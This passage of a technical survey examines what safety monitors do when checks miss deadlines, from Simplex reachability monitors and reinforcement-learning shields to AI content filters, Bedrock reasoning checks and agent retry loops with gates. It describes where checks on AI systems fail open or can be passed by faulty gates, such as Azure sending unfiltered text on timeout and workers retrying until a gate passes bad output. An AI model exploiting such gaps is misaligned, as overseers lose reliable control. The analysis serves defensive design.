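Finding the recoverable set is the hard part. One could simulate the fallback from every point of a grid before the system goes into service. In *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) calculate that this would take 317 million years for a system with 11 state variables and 100 values for each, at a microsecond per simulation. The states between the grid points would still be unchecked.

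For linear systems, the monitor can do much less computation. Engineers can compute an ellipsoid of recoverable states in advance, so during operation the monitor only has to evaluate one formula to check whether the current state is inside. But the ellipsoid leaves out many recoverable states, partly because of its shape and partly because the method assumes that the fallback never needs its motors at full power.

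Bak and colleagues combine the ellipsoid with a prediction during operation. The system may leave the ellipsoid if the monitor can show that the fallback would bring it back without violating any limit on the way. The monitor only has to predict up to the return, because inside the ellipsoid the earlier proof applies. It predicts as follows:

1. Draw a box around the current state.
2. For each side of the box, compute a bound on how fast the state can move in that direction, and move the side outwards accordingly.
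3. Repeat step 2 with the new box until the prediction has covered the required time.
4. If there is time left before the deadline, halve the step size and start again from the original box.

Each pass gives an over-approximation, and smaller steps generally make it tighter. One pass with a coarse step can be enough to prove that the fallback recovers. If that pass fails to prove it, recovery may still be possible, and a finer pass may prove it. The system may leave the ellipsoid only with such a proof, so a monitor without one at the deadline must hand over to the fallback.

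In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, which a motor with limited power has to keep upright. The method let the untrusted controller operate in a region 227 per cent larger than the ellipsoid method allowed. In simulations, the largest possible gain was 247 per cent, so the method reached about 94 per cent of the region that seemed attainable. This is an excellent result, but the pendulum is an easy case because it has only four state variables.

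Limiting the number of steps does not by itself guarantee a time in milliseconds. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, point out that the earlier algorithms become more precise the longer they run but don't come with the worst-case execution time that many safety-critical systems require. They derive a limit on the number of repetitions from a single precision setting, so the monitor could choose the precision that fits the time left. On a small Infineon processor, the lowest worst-case bound was 32.9 milliseconds, which would fit into a period of 50 milliseconds but not one of 20. The designer can check this before the system is switched on.

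### A model racing car with learned controllers

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues applied the same kind of prediction to a one-tenth-scale car. They trained four steering controllers. Two neural networks, one using camera images and the other laser distance measurements, learned by imitating a conventional controller. A third neural network and a linear formula learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. Twenty times a second, the monitor had 25 milliseconds to predict the next second of driving under the current command.

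The monitor first covers one second in ten steps of 0.1 seconds, then halves the step size after each pass. If one of its boxes touches an obstacle, it stops the pass and retries with smaller steps, because the contact might come only from the over-approximation. A pass without contact proves that the car is safe for that second, as long as the model of the car is accurate. The monitor estimates that each new pass will take twice as long as the last, and it doesn't start one if too little time is left. Musau and colleagues don't allow a verdict from a half-finished pass, so the answer is late if a pass takes longer than estimated.

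This rarely happened on the car's own computer. With 25 milliseconds per check, the monitor missed at most 0.07 per cent of its deadlines on average, depending on the controller and speed. With 10 milliseconds, it missed between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. At 20 checks a second, 1.7 per cent is about 20 late answers a minute. The car ran an ordinary version of Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a program gets the processor, so there is no guaranteed upper limit on these measured rates.

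Missed deadlines were a smaller problem than the prediction itself. The table gives the average share of time the learned controller was in control in simulations with six traffic cones on the track.

| Learned controller | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, imitation | 78% | 54% | 38% |
| Laser, imitation | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| Neural network, reinforcement learning | 43% | 13% | 9% |
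| Linear formula, reinforcement learning | 67% | 46% | 27% |

The prediction assumes that the car holds its steering angle for the whole second, although the controller can change it every 50 milliseconds. Near a bend, a fixed angle often leads into a wall, so the monitor rejects commands that would have been harmless. On the real track, most of which was less than a metre wide, the learned controllers drove the car only 9 to 26 per cent of the time. A larger budget would not have helped there, because the monitor usually finished well before the deadline. It stopped early because it kept finding contact until the steps became too small to compute reliably.

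In 1,440 simulated runs of up to a minute, with and without cones, the car crashed 93 times. Of these, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with the two imitation controllers and did not recur in later runs with a longer prediction. The 80 runs on the real track had no obstacles and no crashes. But the fallback did most of the driving, so these runs are weak evidence about how well the monitor handles a learned controller.

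The crashes are consistent with the theory of Simplex, because the experiment left out part of what the theory requires. The fallback was a program that steers towards gaps between obstacles, and nobody had verified it. The monitor checked only whether the untrusted command was safe for one second, not whether the fallback could still recover afterwards. The car could therefore reach a state in which every command leads to a crash. Musau and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that their prediction has provable guarantees but the whole system does not.

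Moving obstacles require a further assumption. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) extend the method to races between two cars and assume that the opponent keeps its speed and direction during the short prediction period. If the opponent swerves, the monitored car may collide even though the monitor finished on time and computed everything correctly.

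### Preparing the answer in advance

The alternative is to do most of the work before the system starts. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares the options for small onboard computers. Prediction during operation lets the untrusted controller do more but takes more computation. A fixed safe region takes very little computation to check, but it must be small enough to be safe in every situation, so the fallback takes over more often. The paper explores a compromise in which engineers identify safe regions at design time and the system constructs the one that suits its current situation.

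*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a mobile robot that stayed within the required 0.9 metres of its planned path. The design was cautious, with a safe region smaller than necessary and a fallback that had to stay in control for 12.45 seconds after each switch. Sharp turns also produced situations that the safety analysis hadn't covered, so the robot stayed within the limit there without a guarantee that it would.

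A robot can also build a fallback into each plan. Holmes, Kousik and colleagues (2020) designed a planner for robot arms in which every motion ends with braking to a stop. Before the arm starts work, the planner computes where each joint could be during such a motion. While the arm moves, the planner uses these results to look for the next safe motion. If it doesn't find one in time, the arm can finish the current motion, including the stop, which the planner has already checked. An unfinished computation then delays the arm but doesn't make it unsafe, provided that nothing unexpected enters its path.

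All of these systems depend on knowing where the obstacles are. If the camera software misses a pedestrian, the monitor may finish on time and still wrongly conclude that the road is clear. A second copy of the same software would probably miss the pedestrian too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the idea to perception, where the learned software works together with a separate safety component.

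A car that switches to its fallback whenever the monitor is in doubt may also never reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this by checking whether a command leaves the mission feasible. A command can carry no risk of collision and still use so much of the mission's remaining budget that the car can no longer reach its checkpoints. This check gives the monitor more to compute before the same deadline.

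### Shields that compute between decisions

A shield is a monitor that blocks unsafe actions and lets the learning agent choose among the rest, whereas the fallback in a Simplex system chooses the action itself. Engineers usually compute the shield in advance for every combination of state and action, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead compute it during operation, only for the decisions the agent is about to face.

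The shield does its computation in the time between decisions. A robot that enters a corridor doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the other end. While it drives, the shield calculates how likely each direction is to lead to a collision within the next $k$ steps. Other robots move in the meantime, so the calculation has to account for every position they could be in when the robot arrives. At the end of the corridor, the shield blocks the directions that are too risky.

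Könighofer and colleagues don't give a worst-case computation time, so the robot may arrive before the shield has finished. They therefore recommend the method only where the agent can do something harmless in the meantime, such as wait. They also advise that the average time between decisions be longer than the average analysis time. Waits are then rare but still possible, because a crowded junction may take far longer than average to analyse.

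In tests on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, the shield improved the agent's performance during training in all cases. But in most experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents trained without one. The shield had kept them from experiencing the consequences of dangerous actions, and penalizing them for blocked actions didn't solve the problem. It is therefore especially risky to let such an agent act alone whenever the shield misses its deadline.

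The shield's verdict is also weaker than a proof of safety. If the model of the environment is deterministic, a shield can guarantee that the agent never enters an unsafe state. Könighofer and colleagues use a probabilistic model, and their shield compares the risk of each action with the risk of the safest one. It always allows at least one action, so the agent never gets stuck, but this means that a robot may move in a direction with a 10 per cent risk of collision if that is the safest direction available.

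Small risks also add up over many decisions. If each decision carried an independent 0.1 per cent risk of collision, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 decisions would be 63 per cent. The shield looks only $k$ steps ahead, so an action that looks safe may lead to a state where every later action is dangerous. A larger $k$ makes this less likely but requires more computation, which makes the shield more likely to miss its deadline.

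### Monitors that skip events

Even monitors that only look up a verdict in a table can fall behind if there are too many events. Some systems limit the time spent on monitoring and let the monitor skip events that would take it over the limit. Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, use a feedback controller that switches monitoring off and on so that the program slows down by no more than a percentage the user chooses.

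When a monitor skips events, what it can still guarantee depends on the requirement. If the rule is "never leave the lane" and the monitor detects the car outside it, the verdict "violated" is correct regardless of what was skipped. If the monitor detects no violation, the car may still have left the lane during a gap. For "don't move until the self-test has finished", skipping can make both verdicts wrong. If the monitor detects the car moving after a gap, the self-test may or may not have finished during that gap. A monitor that treats skipped events as if they had never happened will report a violation even if the car waited correctly.

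A sound monitor has to account for everything that could have happened in the gap. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define such a monitor for an observer who sees only part of a run. It returns "holds" or "violated" only if the observations and a model of the system together determine the answer, and "unknown" otherwise. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) splits "unknown" into more specific verdicts. One means that the monitor may still be able to confirm the requirement but can never refute it, so there is no point in waiting for an alarm.

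A monitor can also report an estimated probability instead of "unknown". Stoller and colleagues train a statistical model of the program on earlier runs and use it to fill the gaps (*Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, 2011). For the self-test, suppose the earlier runs contain 100 similar gaps and the test finished during 98 of them. The monitor could then report a 98 per cent probability that the car complied. This is more useful than "unknown", but correct only if the current run resembles the earlier ones. A learned controller may behave differently after an update, and the estimate would then describe the old version.

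The chance of catching a violation depends on how the monitor chooses what to skip. If it checks one event in five at random, it misses a single forbidden event 80 per cent of the time, but if there are ten separate ones, it misses all ten only 11 per cent of the time. A limit on overhead instead switches monitoring off when there are many events at once. A car produces the most events when it is braking, swerving and tracking several obstacles, which is also when a violation is most likely.

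## What happens when a check on a language model or agent does not finish?

A safety filter on a chatbot has more time than a monitor in a car, but still a deadline, because a user is waiting for the reply. Microsoft's documented default in 2024 was to send the reply unchecked if the filter missed that deadline.

### Azure OpenAI's content filter

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, runs each prompt and reply through classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as hate or violence and rate how severe it is. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the service fails open, and the request still completes "without content filtering", according to an October 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Content filtering*.

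The unchecked reply arrives with status code 200, the usual code for success. The only sign of the failure is an error object in the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to look for. An application that reads only the status code can't distinguish a reply that passed the filter from one that never went through it. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a developer who sends harmful prompts sees what happens when the filter blocks something, while the error object appears only when the filter itself fails.

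It is unclear whether the 2024 statement still holds, because Microsoft's newer overview of guardrails in its Foundry platform, in a copy from June 2026, doesn't cover late or failed checks. The overview explains where the classifiers run and whether they only label text or also block it. Developers should keep checking for the error object.

The newer guardrails can also check an agent's tool calls, a feature that was still in preview in June 2026. A missed check matters more for tool calls, because an unchecked call could delete a file. Some tool calls may also go unchecked without any timeout to report, because the check never starts. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model it uses, so if the developer sets a violence check only in the model's guardrail, nothing scans the agent's tool calls for violence.

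### Text that arrives before its check

Many chatbots stream their replies, showing the text while the model is still writing it. In Azure's default streaming mode, the service holds back a chunk of text, runs the filter on it and releases the chunk if it passes. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends each token immediately and runs the filter at the same time. If the filter finds a violation, the service sends an error and stops the stream.

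In its 2024 documentation, Microsoft guaranteed that this error would appear within about 1,000 characters of the violating text, or roughly 170 English words, all of which the user may have read before the error appears. The mode was then a preview, open only to customers with Microsoft's approval to modify their filters.

The service also reports how far the filter has got. In one sample stream, a user asks for a song's lyrics. When the filter flags the reply, it has cleared only the first 65 characters, counted from the start of the prompt, and the flagged passage runs to character 1,056. An application could hide text until the filter clears it, but the user would have to wait, as in the default mode.

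Microsoft recommends that applications redact text when a late warning arrives. This limits the harm if a person is reading the text, but it doesn't undo commands that a program has already run from the stream.

### Amazon Bedrock's seven results

Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, the AWS product that compares chatbot answers with a customer's rules, can't check a stream at all. The application must submit a complete answer. AWS, in documentation that carries no date, describes a process that amounts to three steps:

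1. Several language models independently translate the question and answer into logic. They produce premises, such as "the employee works full-time", and claims, such as "the employee is eligible for parental leave".
2. The service compares the translations. The share of models that agree is the confidence score, and a translation gets a definite result only if its score reaches a threshold that the customer sets.
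3. An SMT solver compares the premises and claims with the customer's rules.

Suppose the only rule is that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. A full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether she is eligible, and the chatbot answers yes. The answer is true in every situation that fits the rule and the premises, so the result is VALID. If the chatbot had answered no, the result would be INVALID.

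The rule covers only employees with more than 12 months of service. For an employee with six months, the answer "yes" could be true or false, so it would get SATISFIABLE. To get INVALID, the customer would have to add a rule that nobody else is eligible.

Two solver queries are enough to distinguish these results. One checks whether the claims can be true under the rules and premises, and the other checks whether they can be false. The result is VALID if the claims can only be true, INVALID if they can only be false, and SATISFIABLE if they can be either. If they can be neither, the premises contradict each other or the rules, and the result is IMPOSSIBLE. The other three results mean that the service could not complete this comparison for all or part of the text. The table lists the actions that AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends.

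| Result | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claims follow from the rules and premises | Send the answer |
| INVALID | The claims contradict the rules | Rewrite the answer, and block it if rewriting keeps failing |
| SATISFIABLE | The claims hold only under further conditions | Add the conditions or ask the user about them |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or rules contradict each other | Ask the user to clarify, then review the rules |
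| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translations disagree | Ask the user to clarify |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds the processing limits | Split the input, or tell the user that the answer could not be verified |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | All or part of the text matches nothing in the rules | Send the answer without this check, or use another filter |

Only TOO_COMPLEX means that the check reached its budget. It comes without a translation, rules or example situations, so the application gets nothing from the work the service had already done. SATISFIABLE means that the solver finished but information about the employee is missing, so more computation would not help. Developers also need to handle the timeouts that AWS warns about.

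### What VALID leaves out

The solver's step is sound, but the language models can translate the text wrongly. If the employee has worked for 18 weeks and the models record 18 months, the solver will correctly prove a claim about an employee who has worked for 18 months. The confidence score measures agreement between the models, so it could be 1.0 even if they all make the same mistake.

VALID also covers only the claims that the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the rules have no variable for whether the note is genuine, the result might be VALID. The service would probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, and AWS recommends treating untranslated text as a warning sign.

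AWS's sample code can hide this warning. One answer may produce several results, and the code reports the worst to the application. But it ranks NO_TRANSLATIONS as better than VALID, so if the solver proves one claim and the models leave another untranslated, the code reports the whole answer as valid. A developer who copies this code should check for untranslated text separately.

### What the application has to decide

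The application has to make sure that the checks ran, as well as act on their results. One of Bedrock's interfaces runs the checks only when the developer has marked text in the request for checking. If the developer forgets to mark any, the service skips the checks and returns a normal reply without an error. A usage counter stays at zero when this happens, and AWS advises developers to confirm that it is above zero.

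The application can also send a rejected answer back to the language model with the rules it broke, then check the new version. AWS recommends limiting this loop, typically to between two and five rounds. If the answer is still INVALID after the last round, AWS recommends blocking it in the table of results, but the diagram of the loop ends with returning the best answer with a warning. A developer who follows the diagram may show users an answer that the solver has found to contradict the rules. The last verdict is "violated" and should not be treated as "unknown" because the loop reached its limit.

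### Agents that repeat until a check passes

An agent's harness is the software that runs the model's tools and determines when to call the model again. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, September 2026) compares the limits in two recent harnesses. DeepSeek's harness limits the number of rounds but not tokens, price or time, and it counts a task as complete when the agent declares it complete. Microsoft's harness can limit repetitions, but the paper found no documented limit on tokens or time. Both products are changing quickly, so these details may soon be out of date.

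Their own design separates the worker, which is the agent doing the task, from the gate, a program that checks the result. The worker can't change the gate's code. A loop runs as follows:

1. The worker makes an attempt.
2. The gate checks the files and returns "pass", "reject" or "incapacity", which means that it could not judge them.
3. After "pass", the loop ends with DONE. After "incapacity", it ends with ERROR.
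4. After "reject", the worker tries again. If it has no attempts left, or the last few attempts brought no progress, the loop ends with HALT.

A loop can also pause for a person's approval, or end early if someone stops it or the worker changes a protected file. DONE is the only outcome that gives assurance about the result.

HALT means that the worker failed to satisfy the gate, and ERROR means that the gate could not complete its check. If a file from the worker is unreadable, the gate should reject it, because the worker can fix it. If the gate's own reference data is unreadable, the verdict should be "incapacity", because another attempt won't help.

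Before Bhardwaj and colleagues adopted this rule, 24 of their gates returned "incapacity" when the worker produced empty or broken files. In a test with 233 deliberately damaged files, 84 counted as "not judged" and were excluded from the error rate, which made the rate look perfect.

### How many attempts a loop can take

A loop limited to $m$ attempts stops after at most $m$, and the limit on attempts without progress often stops it sooner. In one experiment with a limit of ten attempts, a worker that made no progress stopped after three. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a median of 48 seconds per attempt with a real model, so skipping the other seven attempts would save almost six minutes.

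Larger tasks consist of several linked steps, and a failure in a late step may send work back to an earlier one. Each of these repair rounds restores the attempts of the steps that have to run again. If step $v$ has $m_v$ attempts and the whole task has at most $R$ repair rounds, the total number of attempts $A$ satisfies

$$A \le (R+1)\sum_v m_v.$$

Three steps with five attempts each and two repair rounds take at most 45 attempts. The user can calculate this before the agent starts.

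The proof requires that a repair never reset the count of repair rounds. Otherwise, two steps could send work back to each other forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues use one counter for the whole task and present this as essential, but separate counters would also work if nothing reset them. A crash must not reset the count either, so their program reads it from a saved log. When they kept the count in memory instead, a test that restarted the program never finished.

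The proof also assumes that every call to the worker and the gate ends. The harness cuts off a worker that takes too long, but it never interrupts the gate, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. A task can therefore run past its time limit by as long as the gate takes. If the gate calls an SMT solver without a limit, the solver may never return, so the loop may never stop.

An agent can stop on time without achieving anything. In one loop, the agent's program was returning empty output, so every run used all its attempts and ended with HALT, as the theorem predicts.

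DONE proves only that the gate passed the result. After repairs, the gates passed none of 209 deliberately damaged files, but the defects in those files came from the same collection used to improve the gates. The gates passed 23.3 per cent of files with new kinds of damage.

A larger budget allows more attempts, which raises both the chance of a real success and the chance that a faulty gate passes a bad result. For example, if a gate passes 5 per cent of bad results, independently each time, a worker that produces ten bad results in a row has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

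### Limits on time and cost

In *FAOPs*, Shanghooshabad (October 2026) calculates limits on the time and cost of a whole workflow. A FAOP (Functional Agent Operating Procedure) is an agent's workflow in which every step has declared inputs and outputs. An optional "bounded" extension requires a maximum number of repetitions for every loop and a maximum time and cost for every action. A question to a person also needs a deadline, because the person may never answer. A workflow may not call itself, even indirectly.

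A program can then add up the limits before the agent starts:

- For steps in sequence, it adds their times and costs.
- For alternative branches, it takes the longest time and the highest cost.
- For parallel steps, it takes the longest time but adds the costs.
- For a loop, it multiplies the limits of one repetition by the maximum number of repetitions.

Suppose the agent that tidies the shared drive takes at most 2 seconds to list the files, then makes up to five model calls, one after another, of at most 10 seconds and 4 cents each. The job then takes at most 52 seconds and costs at most 20 cents, plus a small allowance for running the workflow itself. Running two such jobs in parallel raises the cost limit to 40 cents but leaves the time limit at 52 seconds.

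Shanghooshabad proves that every run finishes or reports failure within the calculated limits, provided that the system enforces the limit on each step. If every service that the agent needs is down, it can meet this guarantee without ever succeeding, by reporting failure every time.

The condition about enforcement is hard to meet when a step runs on somebody else's computer. Suppose the agent asks a cloud service to copy 50,000 files and waits 30 seconds. At the timeout, the agent reports failure, but the service may continue copying and charging for it. Shanghooshabad points out that a local timeout doesn't limit the cost of a remote operation, and that the service may need its own limit. The agent should also find out what happened to the original request before trying again, because otherwise two copy jobs may run at once.

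FAOPs also have an optional check that every branch of a workflow can run. It uses bounded model checking. If the checker gives no answer within its limits, the result is "not proved" and the workflow doesn't get the corresponding label.

The table compares what these systems do at their limits.

| System | Limit | Result at the limit | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure content filter (copy from October 2024) | Time, length not stated | Error object: "not filtered" | Sends the text |
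| Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks (undated) | Processing capacity | TOO_COMPLEX or a timeout | None, the application decides |
| Bedrock's rewriting loop (undated) | Typically 2–5 rounds | Result of the last check | Sends the best answer with a warning, or a standard message |
| *Bounded Loops* (September 2026) | Attempts, time and spending | HALT | Ends the run without accepting the result |
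| Bounded FAOPs (October 2026) | Repetitions, time and cost | Timeout or exhausted loop | Runs a bounded error handler or reports failure |

Azure is the only system here whose documented default is to send the text normally when a check does not finish. Whether that is acceptable depends on what effects the text can have.

### Agents that stop before their proofs fit together

Agents can also do the verifying. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) assigns one language-model agent to each function of a C program. Each agent writes a contract stating what its function needs from its callers and what it guarantees in return. Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, then checks the function against the contract.

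The agents work at the same time, so an agent often has to assume a contract for another function before that function's agent has published one. Suppose the function `reverse` reverses a list by repeatedly calling `swap`, which exchanges two entries. The agent for `reverse` assumes that `swap` leaves all other entries unchanged. If the agent for `swap` later publishes a contract without this guarantee, the agent for `reverse` receives a notice and must recheck its proof. It may then ask for a stronger contract.

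These exchanges could go on indefinitely, so each agent has a budget of work cycles, and each cycle has a time limit. These limits ensure that all the agents stop. But if the agent for `reverse` has used up its cycles when the notice arrives, no agent processes it. The old proof then depends on a guarantee that `swap` may not provide.

Lin and colleagues therefore claim soundness only for parts of the program whose agents have all converged. An agent has converged if it is idle, has proved everything it had to prove and has no notices waiting. If all of a part's agents have converged, the properties they set out to prove hold for that part, as long as outside callers meet the requirements of its entry functions. To be safe, the part should include every function that its functions call, since the proof for `reverse`, for example, depends on the contract for `swap`.

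Lin and colleagues measured how the budget affects convergence on six programs. For two modules of a program that reads security certificates, fewer than half of the agents had converged after one cycle, and the share levelled off after about eight cycles. Over the same range, the average share of contract and loop conditions that Frama-C could prove rose from about 90 to 99 per cent across the six programs. Frama-C can therefore prove a high share of conditions even when many agents haven't converged.

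Lin and colleagues' largest result was on the complete certificate program, which has more than 20,000 lines and took the system an average of 339 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5. Frama-C proved all the conditions that directly rule out runtime errors, such as invalid memory access, but only 90.6 per cent of the contract and loop conditions. Some agents had therefore probably not converged, and the soundness claim doesn't cover the whole program. The researchers accordingly describe the result as proving the "near-complete absence" of runtime errors.

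## When is it unsafe to act on an answer given at the cap?

According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, Azure's content filter sends the text anyway when a check runs out of time. The harness by Bhardwaj and colleagues withholds the result instead. The better policy depends on how likely an unfinished case is to be unsafe, and on how harmful it would be to release an unsafe result or withhold a safe one.

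Some unfinished results can err only by raising false alarms, such as an interval from an analysis stopped during narrowing. These results are safe to act on if they already exclude every violation. It is harder to decide how to act on the verdict "unknown".

### The decision rule

Suppose the gatekeeper for the shared drive gets "unknown" for a script and must either admit or block it. Let $p$ be the probability that the script is unsafe, $C$ the cost of blocking a safe script, and $L$ the loss from admitting an unsafe one. Admitting the script costs $pL$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)C$. Admitting is therefore cheaper if

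$$pL < (1-p)C, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p < \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If losing a protected file is 1,000 times as bad as delaying a harmless script, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

This assumes that blocking an unsafe script causes no loss. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives a formula without that assumption. If blocking an unsafe script causes a loss of $B$, perhaps because someone has to investigate it, the threshold becomes $C/(C+L-B)$. The difference is small when $L$ is much larger than $B$, but it matters for systems that can't safely stop.

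The gatekeeper may also be able to ask a person. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the standard result, Chow's rule, for a classifier that gets a penalty of 1 for every mistake and $c$ for declining to answer. The classifier should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is at most $1-c$. With $c = 0.05$, it should answer only if that probability is above 95 per cent. By the same reasoning, if a review of the script costs $R$ and always gives the right answer, it is worth paying for when $R$ is less than both $pL$ and $(1-p)C$.

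*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. This is a serious problem for a classifier that has to rank thousands of similar cases, but less so for a gate, where the decision depends only on whether $p$ is above or below the threshold. If $L$ is between 100 and 10,000 times $C$, the threshold is between 1 and 0.01 per cent, and a $p$ of 17 per cent is too high anywhere in that range.

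### Unfinished cases are not average cases

The rule depends on the probability that an *unfinished* case is unsafe, which can be far higher than the share of unsafe cases among all requests. Suppose a gate receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe. The checker finishes on 98 per cent of the safe requests and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones, and its finished answers are always correct.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
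|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Checker finishes | 9,702 | 60 | 9,762 |
| Checker does not finish | 198 | 40 | 238 |

Of the 238 unfinished requests, 40 (16.8 per cent) are unsafe, compared with 1 per cent of all requests. Unsafe requests are 20 times as likely as safe ones to remain unfinished (40 per cent against 2 per cent), so a timeout raises the odds that a request is unsafe from 1:99 to 20:99.

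Failing open admits 40 of the 100 unsafe requests, even though the checker never gives a wrong verdict. Failing closed blocks 2 per cent of the safe requests. With $L = 1{,}000C$, the total loss is $40{,}000C$ from failing open and $198C$ from failing closed. Failing open results in a smaller loss only if $L$ is less than about five times $C$.

Using the unsafe rate among all requests instead of the rate among unfinished ones can reverse the decision. With $L = 50C$, the threshold for blocking is about 2 per cent. A designer who knows only that 1 per cent of all requests are unsafe would let the unfinished ones through, for a loss of $2{,}000C$, about ten times the loss from blocking them.

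Unfinished requests can also be safer than average. Many tools find violations faster than they prove safety, and unsafe programs often misbehave early, as most of them did in the random simulations by Pérez-Acle. If the checker finished on 99.9 per cent of the unsafe requests but only 90 per cent of the safe ones, it would leave 990 safe requests and on average 0.1 unsafe ones unfinished. Only 0.01 per cent of the unfinished requests would be unsafe, so failing open would have the lower expected loss even with $L = 1{,}000C$. The designer therefore has to measure both finishing rates on the actual checker and the requests it receives.

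The reason a check didn't finish also matters. If the checker's server is down for an hour, every request in that hour goes unchecked, whether it is easy or hard. Those requests are a typical mix, so 1 per cent of them are unsafe. With $L = 50C$, the gate should admit requests during an outage but block those that time out while the server is working normally. A system that records both as "unknown" can't tell them apart.

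### What a sample without failures shows

To estimate $p$, the designer can take a sample of unfinished cases and find out which ones are unsafe, for example by giving the checker a much larger budget or asking an expert. Suppose all $n$ cases in the sample turn out to be safe. If each case had an independent probability $p$ of being unsafe, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives

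$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If all 300 cases tested are safe, the designer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of unsafe cases is below 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, 300 cases would all be safe less than one time in 20.

To get below the 0.1 per cent threshold, the designer needs about 3,000 unfinished cases, none of them unsafe. At 238 unfinished cases per 10,000 requests, collecting them would take about 126,000 requests. A sample of 3,000 requests of all kinds would be quicker to collect but would contain only about 71 unfinished ones.

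The bound depends on correct labels. If the expert recognises only 90 per cent of unsafe cases, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/(0.9n)$. If 30 of the 3,000 cases are still unfinished at the larger budget, the designer can't drop them, because they are the hardest cases and may be the most dangerous. Counting them all as unsafe gives a rate of 1 per cent in the sample, ten times the threshold. The designer must also choose $n$ in advance, because somebody who starts a new count after every failure will eventually get 3,000 safe cases in a row even if the true rate is well above 0.1 per cent.

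Hoeffding's inequality also works for samples that contain failures. For $n$ independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the sample average by $\lambda$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\lambda^2}$. Suppose 12 of 1,000 sampled unfinished cases are unsafe, or 1.2 per cent. Setting $e^{-2000\lambda^2}$ to 0.05 gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.039, so the true rate is at most about 5.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The margin is wide because the inequality holds for any rate, including those near 50 per cent, where samples vary most. More specialised methods give tighter bounds for rare failures.

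Both bounds assume that the cases are independent and that future cases come from the same source as the sample. A sample of 3,000 scripts that one agent generated from the same template may contain little more information than a single script.

### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers face the same question when they use fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzzer never finishes on its own, so testers have to decide when to stop it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) lists what practitioners want to know at that point, including what assurance they get from a fuzzing campaign that found no bugs and when the remaining risk is low enough to stop.

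*STADS* (2018) applies a method from ecology to fuzzing, treating each distinct path that an input can take through the program as a species. A biologist who catches a new species with almost every net has clearly not seen most of the species in the lake. In fuzzing, the method estimates the discovery probability $U$, the chance that the next input takes a new path. A classical estimate divides the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of inputs so far. If 10 billion inputs have produced 200 such paths, the estimate is $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

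In the *STADS* example, the fuzzer had found no crash after 24 hours, but it had found its latest new path only a few seconds earlier, so the lack of crashes alone would have given too favourable an impression. After 100 hours, the estimated discovery probability was about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. The tester could therefore expect to generate another 50 million inputs before finding a new path, which would take about 14 hours at 1,000 inputs a second. The tester can use this estimate to decide whether another day of fuzzing is worth the money.

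If every input that reveals a new bug also counts as a new species, the chance that the next input reveals a new bug is at most $U$. But a path may crash for one value and work for all the others, so a tester who counts only paths as species could miss that bug.

The estimate in *STADS* also describes only inputs from the same fuzzer, so it measures how much that fuzzer still has to discover, not how often the program will fail in use. A bug that the fuzzer would hit once in 50 million inputs may come up every day for a user with an unusual file format.

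Testers also estimate how much of a program's code any input could reach, because a campaign that has covered nearly all of that code has little left to find. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out that nobody can compute this maximum for real programs by analysing their code, so testers rely on statistical estimates. It proposes testing the estimates on artificial programs whose maximum is known, and checking whether an estimate changes when the tester groups the inputs differently. Until the estimates pass such tests, an estimated coverage of 99 per cent is weak grounds for stopping.

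### Programs that have not halted yet

Several researchers have tried to find a cut-off after which a program that is still running will almost certainly never halt.

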